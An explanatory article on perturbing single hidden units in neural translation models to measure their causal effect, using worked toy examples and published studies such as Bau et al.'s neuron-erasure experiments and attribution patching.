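# Perturbing single hidden units to measure their effect on a neural translation model's output

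## What is a hidden unit in a translation model, and why perturb it?

A neural translation model is a neural network that translates a sentence from one language into another. Between the input and the output, it computes several layers of intermediate numbers, each of which is the output of a hidden unit. The units are called "hidden" because these numbers appear in neither the source sentence nor the translation. In node perturbation, a researcher changes the value of one hidden unit while a trained model translates, holds the other units in that layer fixed, and compares the resulting translation with the ordinary one. The difference measures the unit's causal effect.

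In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues ran such experiments on models that translate English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. The first five words of one of their example sentences, "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", are enough to show what a unit is.

### From source sentence to translation

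The model starts by turning each word of "The committee supported the efforts" into a vector, a list of numbers whose values come from training. The part of the network that then processes these vectors is the encoder. In the models of 2014 to 2018 it is usually a recurrent network, which goes through the sentence in order and computes a hidden state at each word from that word's vector and the previous hidden state:

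$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

Five words give five hidden states, $h_1$ to $h_5$. The state at "supported", $h_3$, depends on "The committee" as well as on the verb. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) adds a second recurrent network that runs through the sentence from right to left. The model joins the two states at each word, so $h_3$ also depends on "the efforts".

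The decoder is the part that produces the translation, one word at a time. Earlier encoder-decoder models squeezed the whole source sentence into a single vector of fixed length and gave the decoder only that. Bahdanau and colleagues added attention, which gives the decoder a fresh mixture of the encoder's hidden states at every step. For the $i$-th target word the mixture, or context vector, is

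$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1. A small network computes them by scoring how well each source position $j$ matches the decoder's current state.

Suppose the decoder has already produced "Le Comité" and must translate the verb next. The weights on the five source words might be 0.02, 0.08, 0.80, 0.05 and 0.05 (invented numbers), which would make the context vector $c_i$ mostly a copy of $h_3$, the state at "supported". From $c_i$, its own state and the last word it produced, the decoder computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. If "a" is the most probable, the French sentence is likely to use the past tense, "a appuyé", whereas "appuie" would put it in the present. The decoder takes the chosen word as input to the next step, so a small change inside the network can alter one word and, through that word, the rest of the sentence.

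A hidden state in the models of Bau and colleagues has 500 coordinates. Each coordinate is a unit, which the paper calls a neuron and other authors call a node. A unit's value at a given word is its activation, written $h_t[i]$ for unit $i$ at word $t$. For example, the activation of unit 17 at "supported" is $h_3[17]$. A layer is a set of units that the network computes at the same stage. These models stack two recurrent layers, and the lower layer's states are the input to the upper layer. For the five-word sentence, the top layer alone has 5 × 500 = 2,500 activations. Bau and colleagues ranked only the units in this layer.

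A direction is a vector $w$ of length 1 in the same 500-dimensional space, and the activation along it is the weighted sum $w \cdot h_t$. Suppose the first two units have activations 0.9 and −0.2 at some word. A direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 on these two units and zero on all the others has the activation 0.54 − 0.16 = 0.38. A direction with weight 1 on the first unit and zero on all the others has the activation 0.9, the same as that unit's. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) treats units this way, as the directions that line up with the coordinate axes.

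*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which keeps the encoder and decoder but drops recurrence. Each layer computes a new vector for every word as a weighted mixture over the words of the sentence (in the decoder, over the words produced so far), so "supported" can draw on "efforts" in one step instead of through a chain of hidden states. In the base version, the encoder and decoder have six layers each, and every word has a vector of 512 numbers throughout. Each layer also has a feed-forward step that expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and maps the result back to 512. "Unit" can therefore mean either a coordinate of the 512-number vector or one of the 2,048 inner values. The network also adds the input of each step to its output, which matters for perturbation because a change in a low layer can reach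 higher layers without passing through the steps in between.

### What BLEU measures

To find out whether a perturbation has damaged translation in general, researchers translate a test set with and without it and compare the two scores. The usual score in this literature is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with a human reference translation. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) describes how BLEU is calculated. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, BLEU finds the fraction in the machine translation that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and applies a penalty if the translation is too short.

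For the full example sentence, the reference is "Le Comité a appuyé les efforts des autorités". A perturbed model outputs "Le Comité appuie les efforts des autorités", with the verb in the present tense.

| Length of sequence | In the output | Also in the reference | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 2 words | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 3 words | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 words | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

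The geometric mean of the fractions is 0.489. The output has seven words and the reference has eight, so the mean is multiplied by a penalty of $e^{1-8/7} = 0.867$, which gives 0.424, or 42.4 BLEU. A word counts as a match only as often as it occurs in the reference, so repeating "les" five times doesn't raise the score.

If both example sentences ended after "efforts", no three-word sequence would match, so the geometric mean and the BLEU score would be zero. This is why BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, typically thousands of sentences, before taking the mean. Any wrong word in place of "appuie" would also have given a score of 42.4. BLEU shows that the output moved away from the reference, but not whether the verb changed tense or became nonsense, so an experiment on tense needs a different measure.

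Bau and colleagues report that some perturbations lower the score by around 2 points and others by 15 or more. Even 2 points is a respectable margin between research systems. The larger Transformer of Vaswani and colleagues scored 28.4 on English to German, against 26.36 for the best earlier system, and they presented the gap as a clear advance.

It is less certain whether a human reader would notice. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared metric scores with human judgments on 6,530 pairs of translation systems and estimated that a gap of 2.34 BLEU picks the same winner as human judges 80% of the time. Agreement depends heavily on how the two systems are related. For a gap of 2 points, it is about 90% when one system is an improved version of the other and about 55%, barely above chance, when the systems are unrelated. A perturbed model shares every weight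 with the original, so the 90% is probably the better guide, though agreement may differ when the change is deliberate damage rather than a developer's improvement. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found that among pairs of systems 3 to 5 BLEU points apart, human judges rated about a quarter as similar in quality.

A model that loses 15 points from a starting score of about 28 no longer translates usefully. On English to French, attention raised the score of Bahdanau and colleagues' model from 17.82 to 26.75, a gain of about 9. One of their examples shows the kind of error the lower-scoring model made. The source sentence mentions a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital", and the model without attention ended its translation with "en fonction de son état de santé" (depending on his state of health). Their best attention model reached 28.45,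 and losing 15 points would bring it to 13.45, below the weakest model they trained. These comparisons are rough because scores are not strictly comparable across languages and test sets.

### Presence and use

The older and more common way to learn what a unit does is to look for correlations rather than perturb the model. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019), in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, trained translation models, froze them, recorded the hidden states for words in annotated text, and trained a simple classifier to predict a grammatical label from those states. The classifier predicted English parts of speech with 95.8% accuracy, compared with 90.1% for guessing each word's most frequent label. A researcher can do the same with one unit and one property. If $h_t[17]$ is high at past-tense verbs and low at present-tense verbs, a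 classifier can predict tense from unit 17 alone.

Such a result shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not whether the rest of the model uses it. The decoder multiplies the context vector by matrices of weights, and if the weights that apply to unit 17 are all close to zero, the unit can track tense perfectly without influencing a French verb. Belinkov and colleagues acknowledge that their own evidence is only correlational.

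The classifier may also have detected something other than tense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech, so a classifier can predict part of speech by detecting frequency. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the risk of spurious correlations as considerable because hidden activations have so many dimensions. In Belinkov and colleagues' encoder experiments, the classifier could use up to 4,000 activations per word.

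Studies differ on how often classifiers detect information that the model does not use. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviews two experiments. In one, researchers altered hidden states with the help of a classifier and concluded that classifiers can identify features the model uses. In the other, they removed properties such as part of speech from the hidden states and concluded that classifiers do not always identify such features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cautions that classifiers are good for generating hypotheses, which then need to be confirmed by other means, especially causal interventions.

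Node perturbation is an intervention of this sort. The researcher translates "The committee supported the efforts" once normally and once with $h_3[17]$ set to another value, such as the average value of unit 17 at present-tense verbs. The choice of value matters a good deal. The input and the weights are otherwise the same in both runs, so if "a appuyé" becomes "appuie", the change in unit 17 caused it, and the decoder must be using the information the unit carries. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods, would call the unit a candidate mediator, an intermediate step through which the input affects the output. The survey leaves open whether single units are the right mediators to study, and the answer depends on how the network arranges its information.

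### Localized and distributed representation

A property's representation is localized if one or a few units carry it, and distributed if many units carry it jointly and each helps carry several properties. Bau and colleagues connect their experiments to a long-running debate in cognitive science between "localist" and "distributed" accounts of the brain, and describe a spectrum between the two.

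A toy layer of four units shows why the distinction matters for perturbation. In a localized version, past-tense verbs produce the activations (1, 0, 0, 0) and present-tense verbs produce (−1, 0, 0, 0). In a distributed version, past-tense verbs produce (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and present-tense verbs produce the same values with minus signs. Both versions have a single direction whose activation is 1 for past and −1 for present. This direction is the first unit in the localized version and has weight 0.5 on every unit in the distributed version. Setting the first unit to zero at a past-tense verb reduces the activation along the tense direction from 1 to 0 in the localized layer, which removes the tense information. In the distributed layer, the activation drops only to 0.75, and a decoder that relies on this direction would very likely still produce a past tense. With equal weights on all 500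 units of a real layer, it would drop only to 0.998.

If tense is localized, changing the right unit should change the tense of the translation and little else. If it is distributed, changing any single unit should have almost no effect on tense, while changing the right direction should have a large one. "Distributed" here means spread over units. Tense occupies exactly one direction in both versions of the toy layer, so a property can be spread over all the units and still be very simple to describe in terms of directions.

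### Two meanings of "node perturbation"

Researchers have no settled name for this experiment. Bau and colleagues write about erasing, masking, zeroing out and modifying neurons. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* describes ablating units, or clamping them to a fixed value, as a type of perturbation analysis. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) replaces a neuron's activation with 0 and calls the resulting change in the network's output the neuron's "causal effect". "Node perturbation" covers all of these. Erasure is the special case that sets a unit to zero or removes a direction.

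"Node perturbation" is also an established name for a way of training networks. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Dalm, van Gerven and Ahmad, 2026) describes a method in which the network processes each input twice, the second time with a little random noise added to its activations. The training rule then adjusts the weights to move the activations toward the noisy ones if the noise reduced the error, and away from them if it increased the error. This estimates the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with each activation, without the backward pass that standard training needs.

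Both uses compare the output with and without a disturbance to the activations. Dalm and colleagues point out that perturbing the units one at a time, by a vanishingly small amount, would give the exact derivative of the error with respect to each unit. They reject this method for training because it requires a separate run of the network for each unit, repeated as the weights change. The weights of a finished model stay fixed during analysis, and a sweep over the 500 units of one encoder layer requires translating the test set 500 extra times. The changes are also much larger than training noise. Setting a unit to zero can move it across most of its range, so the derivative at its original value may predict the effect poorly.

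## How is one unit perturbed and its effect measured?

A perturbation experiment follows the same few steps whatever the unit. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set them out for the case where the replacement value comes from another input. With small changes they cover every other case too:

1. Run the model on a sentence and store the activations and the output.
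2. Choose a layer, a unit in it, and the word positions at which to change that unit.
3. Run the model again on the same sentence. Once it has computed the chosen layer, overwrite the unit's activation at those positions.
4. Let the model compute everything that depends on the overwritten number, up to the translation.
5. Compare the two outputs.
6. Repeat over many sentences and average. To rank units, repeat all of this for each unit.

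How far a change can spread depends on when the unit is overwritten. Bau and colleagues overwrote units in the encoder's top-layer states after the encoder had finished and before the decoder started. The encoder had already computed $h_4$ from the original $h_3$, so a change at "supported" could not affect the states of the words after it. If they had overwritten the unit while the encoder was still running, every later state would have changed too. "Holding the other units fixed" therefore applies only to the rest of the chosen layer, because there would be no effect to measure if nothing after that layer changed.

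Experiments also differ in the word positions at which they change a unit. Bau and colleagues set a unit to zero at every word of the source sentence to test how much translation in general depends on it. When they wanted to change the tense of one verb, they overwrote the unit's value only at that verb.

### The effect as a formula

The usual notation comes from the study of causality in statistics:

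$$\text{effect} = E[Y \mid do(h_i = a)] - E[Y]$$

$Y$ is a number that summarizes the model's output, such as the log-probability of the correct translation. $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $a$ is the replacement value, and $E$ is the average over test sentences. $do(h_i = a)$ means that the researcher sets the unit to $a$, overriding the activation the sentence would otherwise produce. The value of $a$ can differ between sentences.

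Leaving out the "do" would change the meaning. $E[Y \mid h_i = a]$ is the average over those sentences in which the unit happened to take the value $a$. If the unit tracks tense, these might mostly be present-tense sentences, whose translations would differ from the rest for many reasons unrelated to the unit. With the "do", the two averages being subtracted cover the same sentences. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, whereas a model can process the same sentence under any number of interventions.

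*The Quest for the Right Mediator* subtracts in the opposite order from this report, so a damaging perturbation has a positive effect there and a negative one here. Papers also differ on when to take the absolute value. If zeroing a unit raises the log-probability of the correct translation by 0.7 in half the sentences and lowers it by 0.7 in the other half, the average effect is zero but the average absolute effect is 0.7.

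### A two-word example

Take the Spanish translation of "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" at the point where the decoder has produced "El Comité" and must choose the verb. Suppose that only two words are possible, "apoyó" (supported) and "apoya" (supports). The decoder gives each word a score called a logit, here 2.0 for "apoyó" and 1.0 for "apoya". It turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum:

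$$p(\text{apoyó}) = \frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0} + e^{1.0}} = 0.73$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, which is 1.0. Suppose a unit with an activation of 0.8 adds its value to the first logit and subtracts it from the second. It contributes 1.6 to the difference, and the rest of the network contributes −0.6. Setting the unit to 0 changes the logits to 1.2 and 1.8 and lowers $p(\text{apoyó})$ to 0.35. Setting it to −0.8 changes them to 0.4 and 2.6 and lowers the probability to 0.10.

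The numbers in this example are invented, and a real unit influences the output through many steps rather than by simple addition. But the example is small enough to check by hand, and it includes most of the choices a researcher faces.

### What to put in the unit's place

Setting a unit to zero is the simplest intervention and needs no data. But zero has no special meaning in the network. For a unit whose activation is normally around 0.5, zero is an unusual value rather than an off state, and it may affect later layers as any other unusual value would.

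A researcher can replace the unit's activation with its mean over a set of sentences. A mean over all words removes the information the unit carries about the particular sentence. A mean over a class of words, such as present-tense verbs, can instead replace information about one tense with information about another.

The researcher can also replace the unit's activation with its value on a second sentence. They run the model on that sentence, store the activation and copy it into the first run. If the second sentence is random, this is called resampling. If it differs from the first in only one respect, for instance "The committee supports the efforts of the authorities", any effect must come from that difference. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer such pairs because they leave unchanged everything the two sentences share, including the language, the topic and the fact that a verb should come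 next. However, someone has to write the pairs. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add that the method requires the two inputs to match word for word at nearly every position, and that suitable pairs may not exist for some tasks.

**A shifted value.** To push a translation from one property to another, Bau and colleagues set the unit to

$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

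where $\mu_1$ is its mean activation for the property they want to leave (say, past tense), $\mu_2$ is its mean for the property they want, and $\beta$ controls the size of the push. With $\beta = -1$ the unit gets the mean of the wanted property, and with $\beta = -2$ it overshoots by the same distance again. The overshoot can be enormous. They turned "a appuyé" into "appuie" by setting a unit to −20, although their models were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network in which a hidden state's coordinates can only lie between −1 and 1.

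The researcher can also add random noise to the unit's original activation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* describes scaling this noise to three times the unit's standard deviation. The result varies from run to run, and the activation retains part of its original information.

In the two-word example, suppose that the unit averages 0.5 over all verbs, 0.8 over past-tense verbs and −0.8 over present-tense ones:

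| Replacement | Value | Logit difference | p(apoyó) | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Mean over all verbs | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Zero | 0 | −0.6 | 0.35 | −0.72 |
| Value at "supports" | −0.8 | −2.2 | 0.10 | −1.99 |
| Shifted, β = −2 | −2.4 | −5.4 | 0.005 | −5.09 |

The unit is the same in every row, but its effect ranges from slight to overwhelming depending on the replacement value. A measured effect therefore means little unless the researcher also reports that value. The choice of value can also change which units look important.

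Overwriting an activation has two effects, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information the unit carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, so later layers may treat the sentence as a different one or receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Spoofing is the goal when a researcher overwrites a unit to change a verb's tense, but it distorts a measurement of how much the model needs the unit. To reduce this distortion, Li and Janson replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average, a method they call optimal ablation. Any constant deletes the same information, so if another constant does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

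*The Quest for the Right Mediator* describes a related trade-off. Setting units to a constant, such as zero or the mean, picks up every unit that affects the output for any reason, including reasons irrelevant to the question. For example, a unit that detects the word "dog" may affect the choice between "is" and "are" after "dog" without encoding grammatical agreement in general. Using matched pairs of inputs is more precise, but it misses every unit that doesn't respond to the one contrast in the pair.

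With a matched pair, the researcher can also copy activations in either direction. Copying the value at "supports" into the run on "supported" tests whether the original activation was necessary for the past tense. Copying the other way tests whether the activation at "supported" is sufficient to restore the past tense. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first noising and the second denoising, and stress that the two are not symmetric. If either of two units is enough to produce the past tense, noising one has no effect because the other still produces it, but denoising either one restores it. If both units are necessary, noising either one removes the past tense, but denoising only one does not restore it.

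### What to measure

**The log-probability of a fixed reference translation.** The researcher feeds the decoder the words of a reference translation one after another, whatever the model itself would have produced, and adds up the log-probabilities that it assigns to them:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

where $x$ is the source sentence and $y_t$ is the $t$-th word of the reference. In the perturbed run of the example, the term for "apoyó" drops from −0.31 to −1.04 when the unit is at zero. The term for the next word, "los", still assumes that "El Comité apoyó" came before it. Both runs thus have the same words as input at every step, and any difference between them comes from the changed activation and what the network computes from it.

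An early score for erased units has this form. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, set one coordinate of a trained network to zero and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Let $S$ be the negative log-probability of the correct label on one example, and $S_{\text{erased}}$ the same quantity after erasing coordinate $d$. The importance of $d$, written $I(d)$, is an average over all examples:

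$$I(d) = \text{average of } \frac{S - S_{\text{erased}}}{S}$$

The printed formula seems to have the wrong sign. It gives a negative score when an erasure hurts the model, and no score can exceed 1. But the paper treats positive scores as harm and reports a score of 104 for erasing the word "masterpiece" from the input of a sentiment classifier. Reversing the subtraction in the numerator resolves both discrepancies. Scores then can't fall below −1, which is consistent with the lowest score in the paper's list of harmful words, −0.90. The corrected score for the unit in the two-word example is (1.04 − 0.31) / 0.31, or about 2.3.

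Dividing by $S$ makes the score very sensitive to how confident the model was before the erasure. If an erasure lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.99 to 0.90, the score is about 9.5. If it lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.25, which most people would consider more damaging, the score is 1.

Li and colleagues used the score on small networks that label words, with 50 numbers per input word and two hidden layers of 50 units. For part-of-speech labels, a few input coordinates had high scores, but scores in the higher layers were lower and more even, so the decision depended less on any one unit. Dropout, which switches off random coordinates during training, also evened out the input coordinates' scores.

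**The distance between next-word distributions.** Instead of following one reference word, a researcher can compare the probabilities of all words before and after the change. One measure that Vig and colleagues use is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_w |P(w) - Q(w)|$$

With the unit at zero, this is 0.38. The measure needs no human translation and registers a shift to any word, but it can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether the change helped or hurt. The same issue arises with other scores. Li and Janson measure loss against the unperturbed model's predictions, and note that many others measure it against the correct labels. With correct labels, a perturbation can turn out to improve the model.

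Another measure is the BLEU score of a new translation decoded by the perturbed model. This score comes closest to what a user would notice, and Bau and colleagues used it to measure the damage from erasing units.

BLEU is too coarse to measure changes in tense, number and gender, so Bau and colleagues measured the share of translations with the wanted property. Software labelled the words of each new translation and matched them to the source words. A trial succeeded if the translation of the perturbed source word had that property.

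The last two outcomes depend on free decoding, in which each chosen word becomes input to the next step. Once the decoder has written "apoya" instead of "apoyó", every later word continues a different sentence. If a later word also changes, the researcher can't tell from the translation whether the unit or the new verb influenced it. A fixed reference rules out the new verb's influence because the decoder receives the reference's words as input instead of its own.

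Free decoding can also hide an effect. If the decoder takes the more probable word, it chooses "apoyó" whenever the logit difference is above zero, which in the example means whenever the unit is above 0.3. Lowering the unit from 0.8 to 0.31 reduces the probability of "apoyó" from 0.73 to just over 0.50 and its log-probability by 0.37, but the translation and its BLEU score don't change.

Even among outcomes that avoid decoding, the choice of scale can change which perturbation looks more damaging. Lowering the unit from 0.8 to 0 and then from 0 to −0.8 reduces the logit difference by 1.6 each time. The probability of "apoyó" falls more in the first step (0.38, versus 0.25 in the second), but its log-probability falls more in the second (1.27, versus 0.72 in the first).

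*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports the same effect in experiments that test where in a sentence GPT-2 XL, a language model, processes a fact about the subject. Changes at the last word of the subject stood out much more when the outcome was a probability than a logit difference. With matched inputs, the paper's ratio for that word was 4.33 on probabilities and 1.22 on logit differences.

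### Total, direct and indirect effects

Changing a unit measures something different from changing the source sentence, and causal mediation analysis connects the two. Vig and colleagues, who brought this framework to language models, explain it with the example of a drug that treats a disease but causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator. In their experiments, the input corresponds to the drug, and a single unit can be the mediator.

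- The **total effect** is the change in the outcome when the input changes and everything in the network responds.
- The **indirect effect** through a unit is the change when the input stays the same but the unit takes the value it would have had on the other input.
- The **direct effect** is the change when the input changes but the unit keeps its original value. It covers every route except the one through the unit.

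They applied this to gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. They defined the total effect as the relative change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or 92.6. To find the indirect effect through a unit, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set the unit's activation at that word to the value it had for "man".

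In the two-word example, suppose the source changes from "supported" to "supports". The unit goes from 0.8 to −0.8. The rest of the network also responds to the new verb, so suppose its contribution to the logit difference goes from −0.6 to −1.4.

| Run | Source verb | Unit | Logit difference | Change in log-probability of "apoyó" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | supported | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total effect | supports | −0.8 | −3.0 | −2.74 |
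| Indirect effect | supported | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.99 |
| Direct effect | supports | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.28 |

On the logit scale, the indirect effect of −3.2 and the direct effect of −0.8 sum to the total effect of −4.0. On the log-probability scale, the two effects sum to about −2.3, but the total is −2.7. Networks contain many nonlinear functions, like the one that turns logits into probabilities, so there is no reason to expect the two effects to sum to the total in general. Vig and colleagues found that they nearly did for gender bias, and called this surprising.

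The direct effect uses the same run as the denoising test above, which puts the activation from "supported" into the sentence with "supports", but compares it with a different baseline. Denoising compares it with the ordinary run on "supports", and restoring this one activation raises the log-probability of "apoyó" by 2.45.

Strictly, measuring an indirect effect requires a second input to supply the unit's replacement value. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* and many other papers use the term more loosely, for any replacement value, including zero.

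The terms "direct" and "indirect" can also be confusing because some authors use them for the routes *from* the unit to the output. A unit in a Transformer can affect the final logits directly, because the network adds its contribution to a running sum that reaches the last layer, or indirectly, by changing what the layers in between compute. Researchers can separate these routes with path patching, which lets the changed activation reach one chosen later component while all the others receive the original. An ordinary perturbation measures the combined effect of all the routes.

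### Estimating the effect from the gradient

Perturbing each of the 500 units in one encoder layer takes 500 runs, which is manageable. Testing every pair of those units would take 124,750 runs, and testing every possible subset would take $2^{500}$. The number of runs also grows when each unit is perturbed separately at each word position. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion such cases for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a single text of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). At a thousand runs per second, that would take a month.

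The shortcut is to use the gradient. One backward pass through the network yields the slope of the outcome with respect to every activation at once. Multiplying each slope by the intended change in activation gives an estimate of the effect:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a - h_i) \times \frac{\partial Y}{\partial h_i}$$

This gradient-based estimate is called attribution patching (AtP) when the replacement value comes from another input. It takes two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass, however many units there are. If the replacement value is zero or a known mean, the second forward pass is unnecessary. The outcome must vary smoothly with the activation, so the method works for log-probabilities and logits but not for the BLEU score of a decoded translation, which stays constant until a word changes and then jumps.

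In the two-word example, the slope of $\log p(\text{apoyó})$ with respect to the unit is $2 \times (1 - 0.73) = 0.54$, with a factor of 2 because the unit acts on both logits. Setting the unit to zero changes its value by −0.8, so the estimated change in $\log p(\text{apoyó})$ is −0.43, while the true change is −0.72.

The estimate is too small because the slope doesn't stay at 0.54. It rises as the probability of "apoyó" falls, reaching 1.29 when the unit is at zero. The estimate gets worse the further the unit moves. It is −0.86 against a true −1.99 when the unit is set to its value at "supports", and −1.72 against −5.09 when it is set to the shifted value of −2.4. Averaging the slopes at the start and end of the move gives −0.73 for zeroing, which is almost exact. Some refined methods similarly average the gradient over several points along the way, which requires extra passes for each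 point. The estimate would have no error if the outcome were the logit difference, because the unit's effect on it is a straight line. Kramár and colleagues note that logit differences may make the method look more accurate than it is for this reason. They used log-probabilities, partly because a logit difference depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks. For example, a perturbation might change the verb to the imperfect "apoyaba", which the difference between "apoyó" and "apoya" could miss.

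An estimate of −0.43 instead of −0.72 would still place the unit high in a ranking. But the estimate is useless when the model starts on a flat part of the curve. Suppose the unit added and subtracted three times its value instead. The probability of "apoyó" would start at 0.985, where the slope is nearly zero. The gradient would predict that zeroing the unit changes the log-probability by −0.07, but the true change would be −1.02. Li and Janson point out that a gradient only describes what happens near the original activation, and that averaging over many inputs doesn't fix this.

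Kramár and colleagues found this failure mainly in attention. A Transformer compares a vector called a query with vectors called keys, then turns the results into attention weights with the same exponential function that turns logits into probabilities. When one weight is close to 1, small changes to the query or a key barely affect the weights, so the gradient is almost zero, although a large change might redirect the attention entirely. They correct this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after that. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two forward passes.

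They also found that the method missed some units whose effects through two routes to the output nearly cancel. Suppose a unit changes the outcome by −1.00 through its direct route and by +0.90 through a later layer, for a true effect of −0.10. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimate becomes −0.01, a tenth of its true size. Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the +0.90 gives an estimate of −1.00. In a network of six layers, the corrected estimate for this unit would be about 0.21, which is twice the true size but large enough to keep the unit from disappearing from the ranking.

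AtP with both corrections is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues perturb the units it ranks highest, one at a time, and discard those with small measured effects, so overestimates are not much of a problem. Units with large effects that are wrongly ranked low don't get this check. To limit that risk, they perturb random groups of the remaining units and compare the groups that contain a given unit with those that don't. This gives a statistical upper bound on the largest effect they could have overlooked. The bound relies on the effects of units in a group roughly adding up.

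In tests on language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain AtP found the most influential components with less compute than the alternatives that don't use gradients, and AtP\* usually missed fewer. GradDrop helped less when effects were averaged over many inputs, since near-cancellation tends to be specific to one pair of texts. None of these models was an encoder-decoder trained for translation. The formula applies unchanged to such a model, but a researcher would have to perturb units directly to check how often it misses an important one.

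## Which units does translation quality depend on?

A translation model has to end its output at the right point. In *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) looked for the hidden units responsible for this. They started with a four-unit LSTM that copies strings of the letters a and b. The value in one unit's memory cell falls by about 1 for each letter the encoder reads, so a string of seven letters leaves it near −7. It rises by about 1 for each letter the decoder writes, and when it reaches zero the decoder ends the string. (Memory cell values, unlike hidden states, can go beyond −1 and 1.) The model copied a string of 28 b's as 27, which they attribute to the steps not being exactly 1.

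No single unit tracked length this closely in their full-size English-to-French model, which had two layers of 1,000 units and was trained on 12 million sentence pairs. They predicted the number of words read so far from the activations and measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in length that the prediction accounts for. The best unit in the second layer, number 109, reached 0.894. Adding unit 334 raised this to 0.936, the best set of seven units they found reached 0.955, and all 1,000 units together reached 0.981.

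Shi and colleagues conclude that units 109 and 334 contribute to the decision to end the sentence. But they observed the units without altering any, so their evidence is correlational. A researcher could test the claim with a perturbation, for example by setting unit 109 to its usual end-of-sentence value halfway through a translation and checking whether the decoder stops early.

### Ranking units by how well they recur

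Bau and colleagues erased units, which they chose without looking for length or any other particular property. They trained 18 models on United Nations documents: three for each of five target languages, and three that copy English back into English. The three models for each language trained on different sets of 500,000 sentences. All 18 are two-layer LSTMs with attention and 500 units per layer. A small network computes each word's vector from its letters, so endings such as "-ed" can influence the vector.

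The ranking is based on a hypothesis from earlier work on image networks. If separately trained models need the same information for a task, similar units should emerge in many of them, and the units that recur should be the important ones.

These recurring units can be found by comparing activations, because all 18 models read English and can process the same sentences. Unit numbers don't help, since unit 17 in one model has no special relation to unit 17 in another. Each unit produces one activation per word, and two units match if their activations rise and fall together over those words. The Pearson correlation $\rho$ measures this, and is 1 for a perfect match, −1 if one activation falls exactly as the other rises, and 0 if there is no linear relation.

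Let $x_i^m$ stand for the activations of unit $i$ in model $m$. The first ranking, MaxCorr, uses the unit's best match anywhere in the other models:

$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{m' \neq m,\; j} \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|$$

The second, MinCorr, finds the best match in each of the other models separately and keeps the worst of these:

$$\text{MinCorr}(x_i^m) = \min_{m' \neq m} \; \max_j \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|$$

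A unit scores well on MaxCorr if it has a close counterpart in at least one other model, and on MinCorr only if it has one in every other model.

The absolute value is there because a unit's sign is arbitrary. Reversing the sign of an LSTM unit and of all the weights that apply to it leaves the network's translations unchanged. A unit that is positive for present tense in one model can therefore have a counterpart that is negative for it in another.

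Unit 8 of the first English-Arabic model, which tracks verb tense, has a much higher MaxCorr than MinCorr. Its best match is a unit in an English-French model, with a correlation of −0.69, so its MaxCorr is 0.69. Its best matches in the three Chinese models are weaker, between 0.18 and 0.51 in size, possibly because Chinese verbs don't usually mark tense. In one of the English copiers, the best match among 500 units is only 0.03, so the unit's MinCorr is 0.03 when the formula is applied to all 18 models. A copier can reproduce "supported" without identifying its tense, and one such model is enough to push a unit down the MinCorr ranking.

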